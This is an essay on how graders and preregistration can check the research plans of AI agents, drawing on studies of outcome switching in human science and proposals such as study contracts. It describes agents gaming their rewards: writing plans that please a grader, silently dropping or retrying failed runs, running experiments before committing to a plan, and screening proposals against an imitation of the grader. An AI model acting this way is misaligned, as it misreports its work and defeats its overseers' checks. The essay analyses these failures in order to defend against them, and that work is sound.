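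Raw agreement between models can look much better than this. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B agreed with the much larger Kimi K2.6 on nearly 80% of verdicts, but two strict graders that each reject 80% of criteria at random would agree 68% of the time.

A grader's agreement with experts can be low partly because the experts disagree with each other. In Goel and colleagues' study, all three experts preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the original model's plan on two. If each expert had simply had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, we would expect about 34 unanimous choices for the trained model and three for the original. The experts therefore agreed that training had helped overall, but showed little sign of agreeing on which goals it had helped with. A fair test would compare the grader's agreement with one expert to that expert's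 agreement with another.

Researchers can check a grader with less effort by planting flaws in plans. A researcher takes a plan that experts have approved, removes the control condition or cuts the sample to a tenth of its size, and has the grader mark both versions. The mark for the criterion affected by the flaw should fall, and the others should mostly stay the same. This would show whether the grader detects the faults that matter most, without needing experts to agree on an overall score.

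Researchers also have to repeat these checks during training, because the agent learns to write plans that appeal to its particular grader. In Goel and colleagues' main experiment, the training grader's marks kept rising, but after about 120 steps the marks from a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, no longer kept pace. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, and Claude-4-Sonnet rated them less cost-efficient, while the training grader rated them more cost-efficient. The researchers therefore used the version of the agent from step 100. A developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use as a check and would need human experts instead.

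## How an agent can win approval with a poor plan

A plan can meet every criterion on a grader's list and still waste compute. An agent rewarded for approved plans will learn to write wasteful plans like this if they take less effort than good ones. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever wins approval.

### Foregone conclusions and safe questions

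Suppose an agent proposes to test whether deleting 90% of a model's training data lowers its accuracy. It plans 23 runs per condition, tunes both models equally, fixes a decision rule and adds a positive control. It also explains what each outcome would mean, but nobody asks how likely each one is. The plan scores well even though the study will teach us nothing, because we can already predict that accuracy will fall.

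A developer can detect a foregone conclusion by asking several readers of the plan to forecast the outcome before approval, and can give the plan little reward if they all confidently predict the same result. But graders who report only their own uncertainty will also reject some of the most useful studies, as a thought experiment in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) shows.

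Imagine an experiment that would settle whether life exists on Mars. 70% of scientists in the field are already certain that there is no life, and the other 30% are certain that there is. Scientists who turn out to be wrong value what they learn at 1, and those who turn out to be right value it at 0.

A researcher whose work will be judged on its results expects to surprise everyone who disagrees with her. If she believes Mars is lifeless, she expects to change the minds of 30% of her colleagues, so the experiment is worth 0.3 to her. If she believes in Martian life, it is worth 0.7. Reviewers of a proposal have to use their own beliefs instead. If they ask only what they would learn themselves, they value the experiment at 0, because each of them expects to be proved right. If they ask what the whole field would learn, 70% of them say 0.3 and 30% say 0.7, for an average of

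0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Advance review therefore weakens the dissenter's incentive, from 0.7 to 0.42 at best, and may remove it. One defence of advance review is that the 0.7 is only the dissenter's own estimate. If Mars is lifeless, her experiment will change 30% of minds, so rewarding surprising results attracts overconfident researchers as well as those who know something their colleagues don't.

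Gross and Bergstrom also simulated 50 researchers, each choosing the most promising of 15 questions. Those who wanted to publish mostly chose questions that divided the field, with opinion leaning somewhat against them. Those who wanted a grant chose questions on which overall opinion was evenly balanced. When reviewers considered only what they themselves would learn, nearly everyone regarded the chosen questions as a toss-up, and nobody proposed to settle a controversy. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that registered reports will favor risk-averse experiments, as grant review does, but they don't claim this would make the format harmful overall.

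This is a model of how reviewers might behave, and it has little data behind it. Its best evidence from real scientists is a survey of researchers who received rapid Covid-19 grants. In the survey, 78% said they would change their research direction "a lot" if they had steadier and unrestricted funding, and 44% said they would then pursue hypotheses that others think unlikely.

The model fits an automated grader rather well. A single language model that marks every plan has one set of beliefs, so it can't represent a divided field unless the developer asks it to. Otherwise, it will probably favour questions whose answers it is uncertain about, and an agent in training can learn which these are. Adding more graders may not help much, since Asaria and colleagues note that language-model agents start out alike even when they come from different model families.

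Safe questions are easier to spot in the full set of approved plans than one at a time, because each may be reasonable on its own, but many will be small variations on plans approved earlier. The developer can require each agent to cite the disagreement its study would help settle, and ask the graders how much each side would have to change its mind. The developer could also reserve part of the budget for the plans on which graders disagree most.

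### Vague decision rules

An agent whose reward ignores the result gains nothing from p-hacking, but it still has a reason to write a vague plan, because nobody can penalize it for breaking a rule it never stated. A plan to "evaluate on standard benchmarks and exclude failed runs" permits almost any choice of benchmarks and exclusions. If results count elsewhere, for instance when the developer decides which agents to keep, a vague plan also lets the agent p-hack by picking the benchmark with the best result.

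A grader can test for vagueness by inventing results and asking two separate models to apply the plan's rule to them. The invented results should include awkward cases, such as a run that crashes halfway or a gain on one benchmark and a loss on another. If one model reports support for the hypothesis and the other doesn't, the rule is too vague.

The remedy is to make the agent submit its decision rule as code, including the rules for excluding data, so that it can't choose its interpretation later. Someone still has to judge the rule separately, because the code may implement a silly one.

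### Plans that read better than they run

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, more than 100 natural language processing researchers wrote research ideas or reviewed ideas blind. The reviewers judged a language model's ideas more novel than the experts', but nobody had tried the ideas out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experienced researchers to carry out the ideas.

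Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing who or what had written it. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. They judged the projects in both groups equally faithful to the original ideas.

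| Average score, out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure. The human ideas' scores barely changed, except for the overall score, which fell by 0.6. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' on all four measures, and these differences are statistically significant. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores than the human ones, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

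Scores before execution also correlated only weakly with scores afterwards in most cases, and for the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. A grader who picked the AI proposals rated most exciting from this set would probably have done worse than one who picked at random.

Some of the fall came from faults that a careful reader could have found in the plan. Reviewers of the finished papers complained about missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs, which reviewers of the bare ideas had almost entirely overlooked. To save time and money, the researchers also replaced human evaluation with automatic scoring in six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones. One of the six had scored high on excitement partly because it included ratings from native speakers, and a later reviewer criticized the paper for lacking manual evaluation. Leaving out these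 six ideas did not change the conclusions, however.

The rest of the fall is harder to interpret. Reviewers of the bare ideas often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see whether it had, and their scores often depended heavily on this. A sound plan can lead to a method that doesn't beat its baseline, and a results-blind reviewer wouldn't hold that against the plan. So we can't tell from the study how much of the fall in the AI ideas' scores reflects bad planning and how much the ordinary penalty for a null result.

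The agent used a 2024 model, and all the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, so today's agents may show a smaller gap. But nobody had trained this agent to score well with a grader. Goel and colleagues did train theirs that way, and the experts preferred its plans overall but found them less feasible than the original model's.

A persuasive but unworkable plan often depends on resources the agent doesn't have, or leaves important steps for someone else to work out. Si and colleagues dropped one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method. A grader can check for missing steps by giving the plan to a second agent and counting the decisions it has to make. The developer can also require a cost estimate for every step and reject plans that exceed the budget.

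Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the outcomes of past experiments to predict how effective an idea will be, and using its predictions as a reward. This reward would not depend on the results the agent obtains, but it would teach the agent to propose ideas that resemble past successes and avoid ones that are unlikely to work, even when a failure would be informative. Si and colleagues also suggest using the outcomes themselves as a reward, which would be an execution reward.

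### Floods of proposals

The small call in Research City that drew close to a hundred proposals is an early case of what Asaria and colleagues call proposal inflation. Human scientists write few grant proposals because each takes weeks. An agent can write one quickly, so time no longer limits the number of proposals in the same way.

Submitting many proposals improves an agent's chances of approval even if none of them is good. This is a form of p-hacking that exploits random error in the grader's marks before any data are collected. Suppose the marks are out of 100 and the error has a standard deviation of 5 points. If an agent submits ten equally good proposals, the highest mark will be about 8 points too high on average. With a hundred proposals, it will be about 12.5 points too high.

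Many of the extra proposals will also be repeats. Asaria and colleagues cite a finding from the ideation study that only about 5% of 4,000 ideas generated by a language model were not duplicates, which leaves roughly 200. Repeats become more common as the number of proposals grows. If each idea had been drawn at random from 200 equally likely ones, the first hundred would have included about 79 different ideas. Labs with different mandates, like those in Research City, may repeat each other less than a single agent repeats itself.

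Duplicate proposals can waste money and mislead readers. Twenty honest tests of the same false hypothesis, worded differently each time, will probably produce at least one false positive. The developer should group proposals by meaning before scoring them and fund one from each group. Any others it funds should be declared as replications, with all the results reported together.

### Plans written after the result

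An agent can write an excellent plan by running the experiment first. It can use that run to check that the steps are feasible, measure how noisy the data are, and make a prediction that will come true. The agent benefits even if the reward ignores the result, because it can quietly drop the studies that went wrong and submit those that ran smoothly. If positive results count anywhere, it can select for those too. A time stamp doesn't prevent this, since it shows only that the plan came before the run the agent chose to report.

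When experiments take minutes, an agent can easily try many specifications before its plan is approved. *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents*, a set of slides about studies that use AI agents as participants, warns that cheap experiments and flexible evaluation create a high risk of this kind of search. Signs of it include computing jobs that resemble the plan but ran before its approval, and odd exclusion rules or sample sizes that make sense only in hindsight. A developer, unlike a journal editor, can log every job. But the logs won't show what the model read in training, which may include the published answer if the plan uses a public dataset.

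The safest arrangement is one in which the data do not exist when the agent commits to its plan. Thomas and colleagues, who proposed preregistering for the next language model, designed their protocol for research that uses such a model as a measuring instrument, for example to label texts. Small changes to the prompt or settings can change the labels, so a researcher can keep adjusting them until the result is significant. Their protocol has four steps:

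1. The researcher settles the prompts, settings and analysis using current models.
2. The researcher specifies which future models will be eligible.
3. The researcher preregisters both.
4. The researcher runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

A researcher can't tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. Waiting for a newer model only works if the researcher commits first, since otherwise they could search through settings on that model too. Four of the six models released after the team's own preregistration still allowed at least one p-hack.

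The team tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether people or AI wrote 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews was zero. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, and the second day was lower in calories half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings, and counted a p-hack when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. On the next model released, 17 of 23 p-hacks disappeared in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second. In the preregistered part of the study, six of seven disappeared.

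The threshold for the diaries is loose enough that a model guessing at random would meet it, by picking the second day at least 53 times out of 100, in about 31% of attempts. About 69% of purely lucky p-hacks should therefore disappear on any fresh attempt, which is close to the observed 73%. This suggests that the protocol helps in this task mainly because a new model provides new data, which is also the reason to expect the same principle to work elsewhere.

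Thomas and colleagues recommend building the protocol into AI research systems. In their study, the median wait for a new model was about ten days. That is a long time for an agent that can finish a study overnight, although it could work on other plans while it waits. The register also has to be public and reject near-duplicates, so that an agent can't hide the configurations that failed.

In experiments that train models, the grader could choose new random seeds after approving the plan, so that an agent couldn't rely on a lucky run. New seeds would not help if the agent had already learned that deduplication works on that dataset, because the effect would appear with any seeds. The result would be correct, but the agent would be rewarded for a question it had already answered. To prevent that, the grader would also have to change the dataset.

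If new data are unavailable, the agent can make its commitments in two stages. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a protocol in which researchers fix the learning problem, variables, metrics and baselines before training, then make a second commitment after validation but before they open the test data. A developer can enforce this by keeping the test data on a separate machine until the agent has made its second commitment.

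### Fees, caps, lotteries and trial runs

Asaria and colleagues list an application cost, a cap on proposals per lab and a quick triage before full review as possible answers to proposal inflation, but have not chosen among them. An application cost makes hopeless proposals unprofitable. If approval is worth 1 and each application costs 0.05, an agent loses on average by submitting anything with less than a 5% chance of approval. But the cost could also deter bold proposals, which may have a low chance too, particularly if Research City's boldness judge really is too harsh. Refunding the cost for any competent proposal, funded or not, would reduce this side effect.

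A cap protects the graders' time, but agents can get around it. On an open platform, someone can register more labs. An agent can also write a hundred proposals, score them privately with an imitation of the grader, and submit only the best. The grader then receives one proposal but gives it the same inflated mark. Imitating the grader is easiest when it is a copy of the agent's model, as it was in Goel and colleagues' training, so a cap works better with a grader that the agent can't reproduce.

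The lottery near the funding line, which Asaria and colleagues suggest as a check on early winners, would also give applicants less reason to polish a plan for a few extra marks. But if every proposal gets a ticket, labs gain by submitting many. Suppose 20 proposals compete for five grants. A lab with one proposal has a 25% chance of a grant, and a lab with four has a 72% chance of at least one. Each lab should therefore get one ticket however many proposals it submits. A persuasive but unworkable plan that scores well above the line would still be funded, because it would not enter the lottery.

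None of these measures uses the result of the proposed study, but past results can affect them. If labs pay application fees from credit they earned through earlier successes, a lab with a run of null results may be unable to apply. Triage has the same weakness if it relies on a lab's reputation and that reputation depends on positive findings.

Of these remedies, only running a random sample of approved plans can catch a plan that looks right but doesn't work. As with audits of careless studies, the sample must be large enough, or the penalty heavy enough, to outweigh the effort an agent saves by writing a merely persuasive plan.

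Someone other than the proposing agent should carry out the sampled plans, because the proposer could fix a bad plan while carrying it out. Human researchers are expensive. Si and colleagues paid each of theirs about $2,700 on average, not counting computing costs. Agents cost less, but a failed run is evidence against the plan only if the agent that ran it was competent.

Trial runs can easily bring results back into the reward. The developer can check whether the plan was complete, whether its estimates of cost and noise were accurate, and whether its positive control worked, without considering the main finding. If it asks instead whether the new method beat the baseline, it has created an execution reward for a tenth of the plans. If each success in the sample earned a bonus of 1, an agent could gain 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 per plan on average by proposing to test an idea it already expected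 to work, with a 90% chance of success, instead of one with a 30% chance.

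## Switched outcomes and undisclosed changes of plan in human studies

A registered plan restrains researchers only if someone compares it with the finished paper, and reviewers rarely do. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 survey of reviewers for medical journals in which only 34.3% had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. Outsiders who make the comparison usually find undisclosed changes. Some are trivial or sensible, so a checker also needs a way to tell which ones matter.

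### Missing and added outcomes in clinical trials

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT lets authors change their outcomes if they declare and explain the change, so the team counted declared changes as correct. The team compared each paper with the protocol written before the trial began or, if none was public, with the registry entry. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check.

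Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The researchers had planned 97 primary outcomes, the ones meant to decide whether a treatment works. They left 19 of these out of their papers and demoted another four to secondary outcomes. They also left out 367 of 818 planned secondary outcomes, and added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

Extra outcomes raise the risk of a false positive just as extra analyses do. The average trial had planned about 14 outcomes. If these were independent, a useless treatment would have about a 30% chance of looking significantly better on at least one of them, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome chosen in advance.

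The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs online.

The editors at *Annals* defended themselves by writing that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". CONSORT already allows outcomes to change, as long as authors declare it. The *New England Journal* replied that it had no space for every secondary outcome, although the papers in the study contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new ones. It added that interested readers could compare the documents. *JAMA* considered registry errors the responsibility of the people who run the registry. *The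 Lancet* printed replies from the trialists, and Goldacre and colleagues judged that most of them also misunderstood what correct reporting requires.

The editors also disputed the coding, saying that the team had required the wording of plan and paper to match exactly. Goldacre and colleagues deny this, and they know of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they recorded. But they treated all discrepancies alike. An outcome measured at week 4 instead of week 8 counted as a new outcome, and the team didn't assess whether any change affected a trial's conclusion. The 87% is therefore the share of trials with incomplete reporting, and the share with misleading conclusions must be smaller.

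Some evidence suggests that the changes favour positive results. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined this and found that switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials. A 2024 study of stroke trials, described in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, linked negative findings with omitting planned outcomes and positive findings with adding new ones.

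The five journals were not unusual. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) pooled 89 articles comparing registrations with publications, nearly all of them in medicine. The group estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and between 50% and 75% in a secondary one. It wanted to count only undisclosed changes, but 57 of the articles didn't report whether changes had been disclosed. Results also varied widely between articles, and the group would expect a new article to find a primary-outcome discrepancy in anywhere from 10% to 68% of studies.

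*Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology, of which 76 had a major discrepancy. In 32 of these, the researchers had measured the primary outcome at a different time from the one they registered. This was the most common change and may be among the hardest to notice. Researchers had dropped a registered primary outcome in 21 trials, promoted a secondary outcome in 13, demoted a primary one in six and introduced a new one in four.

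### Psychology and economics

In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes and colleagues examined the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. These papers, published between 2015 and 2017, had 38 plans between them. The researchers set aside four because they couldn't be sure which document was the final plan, and seven because the plans lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. They compared the remaining 27 with the published studies.

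Two studies followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 (89%) had at least one deviation that their authors did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or in the rules for excluding participants (12). The researchers gave studies with vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so those studies were less likely to be counted among the 24.

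Claesen and colleagues also asked the papers' authors to check these assessments, and 19 of the 23 corresponding authors replied. The replies led the team to change 14 of its 162 assessments. Some authors explained that they had changed an analysis because a reviewer suggested it, or that the plan contained a typo. Others had thought a detail too obvious to mention, such as removing duplicate entries from the same internet address. A few argued that missing the planned sample size by a handful of people didn't count as a deviation. These explanations are believable, and Claesen and colleagues say they have no evidence of deliberate concealment. But readers of the papers couldn't tell whether a change was harmless or had been made because it suited the authors.

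Researchers also change their hypotheses after registering them. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, 57% added a new one, and 18% changed a hypothesis's direction. Changing the direction is the hardest to defend, because a researcher who predicted an increase and found a decrease can then present the decrease as a successful prediction. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a separate check of 300 psychology studies, found that researchers kept to their planned measures fairly well and departed from their plans mostly in data collection, statistical models and the exclusion of participants.

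Economists and political scientists call their registrations pre-analysis plans. Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, read 195 of them from 2011 to 2016 and compared 93 with the papers that followed. In 19% of cases, the statistical model differed from the planned one, and only one of these 14 cases was disclosed. Claesen and colleagues, summarizing the same study, report that over a third of the papers departed from their planned hypotheses. A further 18% tested hypotheses not in the plan, and 82% of those did not disclose it.

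Ofosu and Posner also found that many plans were too vague to violate. Only 68% specified the exact statistical model, 25% had a rule for missing data and 8% had one for outliers. All the researchers who had set rules for missing data, outliers or participants who didn't comply with their treatment followed them. This group is small and probably careful, but the result suggests that researchers follow specific rules once they have written them down.

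### A retracted paper about rigorous methods

Experts on preregistration can get it wrong too. In November 2023 Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues published *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, which reported on a six-year project at four universities. The laboratories had discovered and replicated 16 new findings using preregistration, large samples and faithful replications. Brian Nosek, a co-founder of the Center for Open Science, was one of the 17 authors. The paper concluded that the high replication rate "justifies confidence in rigor enhancing methods", and in a UC Santa Barbara press release a project member called it "an existence proof".

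*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. According to Jessica Hullman's blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), the journal had investigated for more than seven months after a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer. Another post, *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), quotes the editors' reasons. According to the editors, the authors misstated the hypotheses the project set out to test and did not preregister the measures and analyses behind the title's claim, despite saying in the paper that they had. They also chose outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and reported their work incompletely.

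In the retraction notice, the authors agreed to withdraw the paper because it wrongly described the whole project as preregistered, but they disagreed with the editors' other concerns.

The dispute is about which claim a preregistered plan covers. If a laboratory preregisters an experiment on advertising, for example, the plan protects the finding about advertising. It doesn't fix how the team will later measure replicability across 16 experiments, which was the subject of the paper. The 16 findings may still be true, and rigorous methods may well produce more replicable results, but the paper can no longer serve as evidence that they do. Its incorrect statements also passed peer review, so evidently nobody had checked them closely enough against the registrations.

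### Judging a change of plan

A rule that forbids all changes would force researchers to run analyses they know to be wrong. A rule that allows any disclosed change would let them p-hack in the open. A checker can steer between the two by asking four questions:

1. **What changed?** The checker compares the paper with the last version of the plan dated before the study began, and records every difference in outcomes, timing, sample, exclusions and analysis. If the plan is too vague to compare, the answer should be "can't tell" and not "no change". Claesen and colleagues cite a review of gambling studies in which this applied to 40.6% of the scores.
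2. **Had anyone seen the data?** A change made before the data exist can't depend on the result. If the data did exist, it matters what the researchers had looked at. In a trial, the average across all patients reveals much less than a comparison of the treatment and control groups.
3. **Did the authors disclose it?** Readers need to know what changed, when, and why.
4. **Does the conclusion depend on it?** Ideally the authors report the planned analysis next to the new one. In one of the studies Claesen and colleagues examined, the authors had excluded four people who ignored the instructions, which was not in the plan. They said so, and reported that including the four changed none of the results.

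Cummins and colleagues refer to a related criterion from the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who asks whether a deviation makes the test of the hypothesis less severe. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would very probably fail it. Recruiting 81 children instead of 80 hardly affects severity, but choosing the outcome after seeing the results greatly reduces it.

Cummins and colleagues also invent a trial comparing a weekly diabetes drug with a placebo, with a target of 300 patients. The registered primary outcome is the change after 24 weeks in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The trial's paper instead reports the proportion of patients whose HbA1c is below 7.0% at week 24.

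Suppose the team recruits all 300 patients and assigns half to each group. HbA1c falls by 0.2 percentage points more with the drug than with the placebo, which is not significant (p = 0.12). But 68 of the 150 patients on the drug reach an HbA1c below 7.0%, against 50 on the placebo, which is significant (p = 0.03). Whether the trial supports the drug depends on when the team changed the outcome.

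| When the team changed the outcome | What the paper discloses | How to read p = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any patient reached week 24 | The change, its date and the reason | As the result of a planned test |
| Before any patient reached week 24 | Nothing | Probably sound, but readers can't know this without a dated amendment in the registry |
| After comparing the two groups | The change, its date and the reason | As an exploratory finding in a trial with a null result |
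| After comparing the two groups | Nothing | As outcome switching |

The patients, data and arithmetic are the same in every row. In the first row, the team might have changed the outcome because a regulator asked for one that doctors find easier to interpret. The team couldn't have known which outcome would favour the drug, so the test keeps its 5% false-positive rate. In the third row, the team might sincerely give the same reason, but it probably wouldn't have changed the outcome if the planned one had been significant.

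Choosing between only these two outcomes does moderate damage, because they measure nearly the same thing. If their test statistics have a correlation of 0.8, a team that reports whichever is significant has a false-positive rate of about 8%. But readers can't see how many other outcomes the team would have been willing to try. Although disclosure makes the third case honest, the finding still isn't a planned test, and another trial would have to confirm it.

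The reason for changing the sample size also matters. In the trial that Cummins and colleagues describe, the team stops after recruiting 212 of the planned 300 patients and gives slow recruitment as the reason. This reduces the trial's power somewhat but introduces no bias. If the team had stopped because early results looked favourable, the p-value would be too small.

### Software that compares plans with papers

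Checking papers against their registered plans by hand is slow, so several groups have built tools to help. RegCheck, from Cummins and colleagues at the University of Bern, is free and works in psychology, medicine, economics and animal research. The user chooses which items to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. The software splits the plan and the paper into short passages and retrieves those closest in meaning to each item. A language model then reads these passages and gives a verdict of deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. It judges each item separately, so a mistake about the hypotheses doesn't affect its verdict on the analysis. The report quotes the passages for a human to check.

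In the developers' illustration, RegCheck flags the switched diabetes outcome and the early stop. It also flags a small change in who could take part, of a kind that human readers easily miss. The plan excluded patients whose kidney function was below 30 on a standard scale, while the paper excluded those below 45.

Nobody has yet published a formal measure of RegCheck's accuracy. In July 2026, Cummins and colleagues reported only their impression that it is "generally very accurate" and sometimes catches changes they had missed. They are comparing its results with those of human coders, and aim for it to match the coders as often as the coders match each other. This target is sensible because researchers often disagree about what counts as a deviation, but coders can also agree because they overlooked the same change. The developers therefore also plan to test RegCheck on artificial papers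 with planted inconsistencies, where they know the right answers.

*An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* reports better figures for a narrower task, comparing a trial's registration with the results posted later on ClinicalTrials.gov. Its language-model system caught 97% of the cases in which outcomes had changed, and 95% of the cases it flagged were correct. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model, whereas COMPare needed hours of skilled work. But both documents come from the same registry and list outcomes in a similar form. Journal articles scatter the same information over many pages and often use different names, so we should expect lower accuracy there.

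The share of correct alarms also depends on how common changes are. If half the trials in that test contained a change, the reported figures would imply that the system raises a false alarm for about 5% of unchanged trials. In a set of studies where only 10% had changes, about a third of the same system's alarms would then be false. A human would need to confirm each alarm before anyone was penalized.

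These tools mainly identify what changed. A model can also check whether the paper discloses the change, but it usually can't determine when the researchers first saw their data, and it can't rerun the planned analysis from the text alone. So Cummins and colleagues let experts decide whether a deviation threatens the conclusion.

Finding a discrepancy also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The TARG group mentions a trial in which sending peer reviewers information about a study's registration did not reduce discrepancies. The group has also tried assigning one reviewer specifically to look for them, in a feasibility study called *Discrepancy review*. Claesen and colleagues suspect that registered reports do better because reviewers who approved the plan also see the finished paper and can hold up its acceptance. The plan still has to be available, though, and they note that Hardwicke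 and Ioannidis could not find some of the plans journals had accepted.

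## Checking that an agent carried out the study it proposed

A developer can check an agent's work more thoroughly than a journal can check a scientist's. The agent works on a computer, so the developer can compare the approved plan with the agent's code and the logs of its runs, not only with the finished paper. This works only if the plan is precise enough for software to read and the agent can't edit the plan or the logs.

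### The approved study as a contract

In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Eitan Waks and Ben Glocker of Imperial College London propose turning the approved plan into a "study contract" with eight parts. The table shows what each part might contain for a study testing whether a new optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model during training) improves accuracy.

| Part of the contract | Example |
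|---|---|
| Question and scope of the claim | Does the new optimizer raise accuracy on this benchmark? No claims about other tasks |
| Data | Version 2 of the dataset, with a fixed split into training and test data |
| Conditions | New and old optimizer, with equal tuning |
| Metrics and decision rule | Mean test accuracy, and the confidence interval that would count as a gain |
| Expected runs | 12 random seeds for each optimizer, 24 runs in all |
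| Evidence owed | A log and a results file for every run |
| Approval | Who approved which version |
| Permitted adaptations | The agent may restart a run after a hardware failure, with the same seed |

The agent can read the contract and propose changes, but only an authenticated human can approve them, and a "yes" typed into the chat doesn't count as approval. On approval, the software stores a digital fingerprint of the contract and of the program that turns it into runs. If anyone later alters either one, its fingerprint no longer matches and the approval lapses.

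A matching fingerprint proves only that a file hasn't changed. The program may still have translated the plan wrongly, or the logs may not record what happened. Waks and Glocker therefore assume that the developer collects the logs through a channel the agent can't rewrite.

Some systems rely on the agent to keep its own records. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent commits its plans before the experiments that use them and marks each claim as exploratory or not. A single command then regenerates the reported numbers. This makes checking much easier, but the agent can still leave something out. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) uses a weaker safeguard. Its template requires researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data, which the paper acknowledges doesn't guarantee compliance. The paper also recommends archiving every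 input and output of a commercial model, because the model's behaviour may change even if its version name doesn't.

### Six ways to drift from the plan

Waks and Glocker list six ways in which a study can drift from what the human approved, none of which requires deception:

1. The plan leaves a choice open, such as the baseline or the data split, and the agent makes it after seeing the data.
2. The human approves one version and the computer runs another. Printing the plan's fingerprint in the report doesn't help if nothing ties the plan to the code that ran.
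3. A change that looks like engineering alters the science. Batch size, the number of examples a model processes at once, may look like a question of memory, but it can affect how well the model learns. The contract has to state which settings the agent may change.
4. Failed, cancelled or unstarted runs disappear from the count.
5. The claim outgrows the evidence, for example when a benchmark result becomes a claim about patients.
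6. Nobody can reconstruct the study without the agent's private chat or memory.

They have not tested whether an agent under pressure to score well actually drifts in these ways.

### When 20 of 24 runs succeed

Waks and Glocker illustrate disappearing runs with an example study in which 20 of 24 planned runs succeed. A judge who reads only those 20 results may find them consistent.

Suppose this happens in the optimizer study. All 12 runs with the old optimizer finish, with an average accuracy of 70%. With the new one, eight runs finish at an average of 72%, while the other four become unstable and stop at an average of 60%. An agent that reports only the finished runs finds a gain of 2 points. If the plan counts an unstable run at the accuracy it had reached when it stopped, the average for the new optimizer is

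(8 × 72 + 4 × 60) / 12 = 68

and the gain becomes a loss of 2 points. But if the four runs had stopped because a machine lost power, leaving them out would cost some precision without favouring either optimizer. So the right average doesn't always include all 24 runs. The plan has to fix in advance how to treat each kind of failure, and the record has to account for every planned run.

Retries can hide the problem completely. The agent could rerun the four unstable cases with new seeds until they finished and report 12 completed results for each optimizer. Under a contract, a retry is another attempt at the same planned run, so the record would show 24 planned runs and at least 28 attempts.

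A fidelity score should reward an agent for accounting for every run it planned, including those that failed. Suppose four of 24 planned runs fail because the new optimizer is unstable. That instability is a result, so giving the agent 20/24 would penalize it for what it found. The agent should get full marks if it reports the four failures and applies the rule it planned for them, and no marks if it silently drops them.

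A developer could list everything the contract requires, such as the runs, the main analysis and the quality checks, and score the agent on

fidelity = (items done + items missed for a permitted reason) / all items

with a score of zero for any concealed change. The permitted reasons have to be in the plan. Otherwise, an agent could get full marks by carefully documenting that it had skipped everything.

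### Why the output is not enough

Suppose two agents submit identical files, neither of which includes results from a second dataset. One agent's contract required the second dataset and the other's made it optional. The first study is incomplete and the second is complete, but anyone who sees only the files has to treat them alike:

P(flag | files, item required) = P(flag | files, item optional)

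For pairs like this, a judge flags incomplete and complete studies at the same rate. A more capable judge can't do better, because the files don't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

Waks and Glocker illustrate the problem with eight sound study packages and a copy of each with one planted fault. A rule-based checker that compared the approved study with what had been run caught all eight faults and passed all eight sound packages. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then judged the packages one at a time, without access to the approved study.

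| Planted fault | Models that flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the approved and executed versions differ | 18 |
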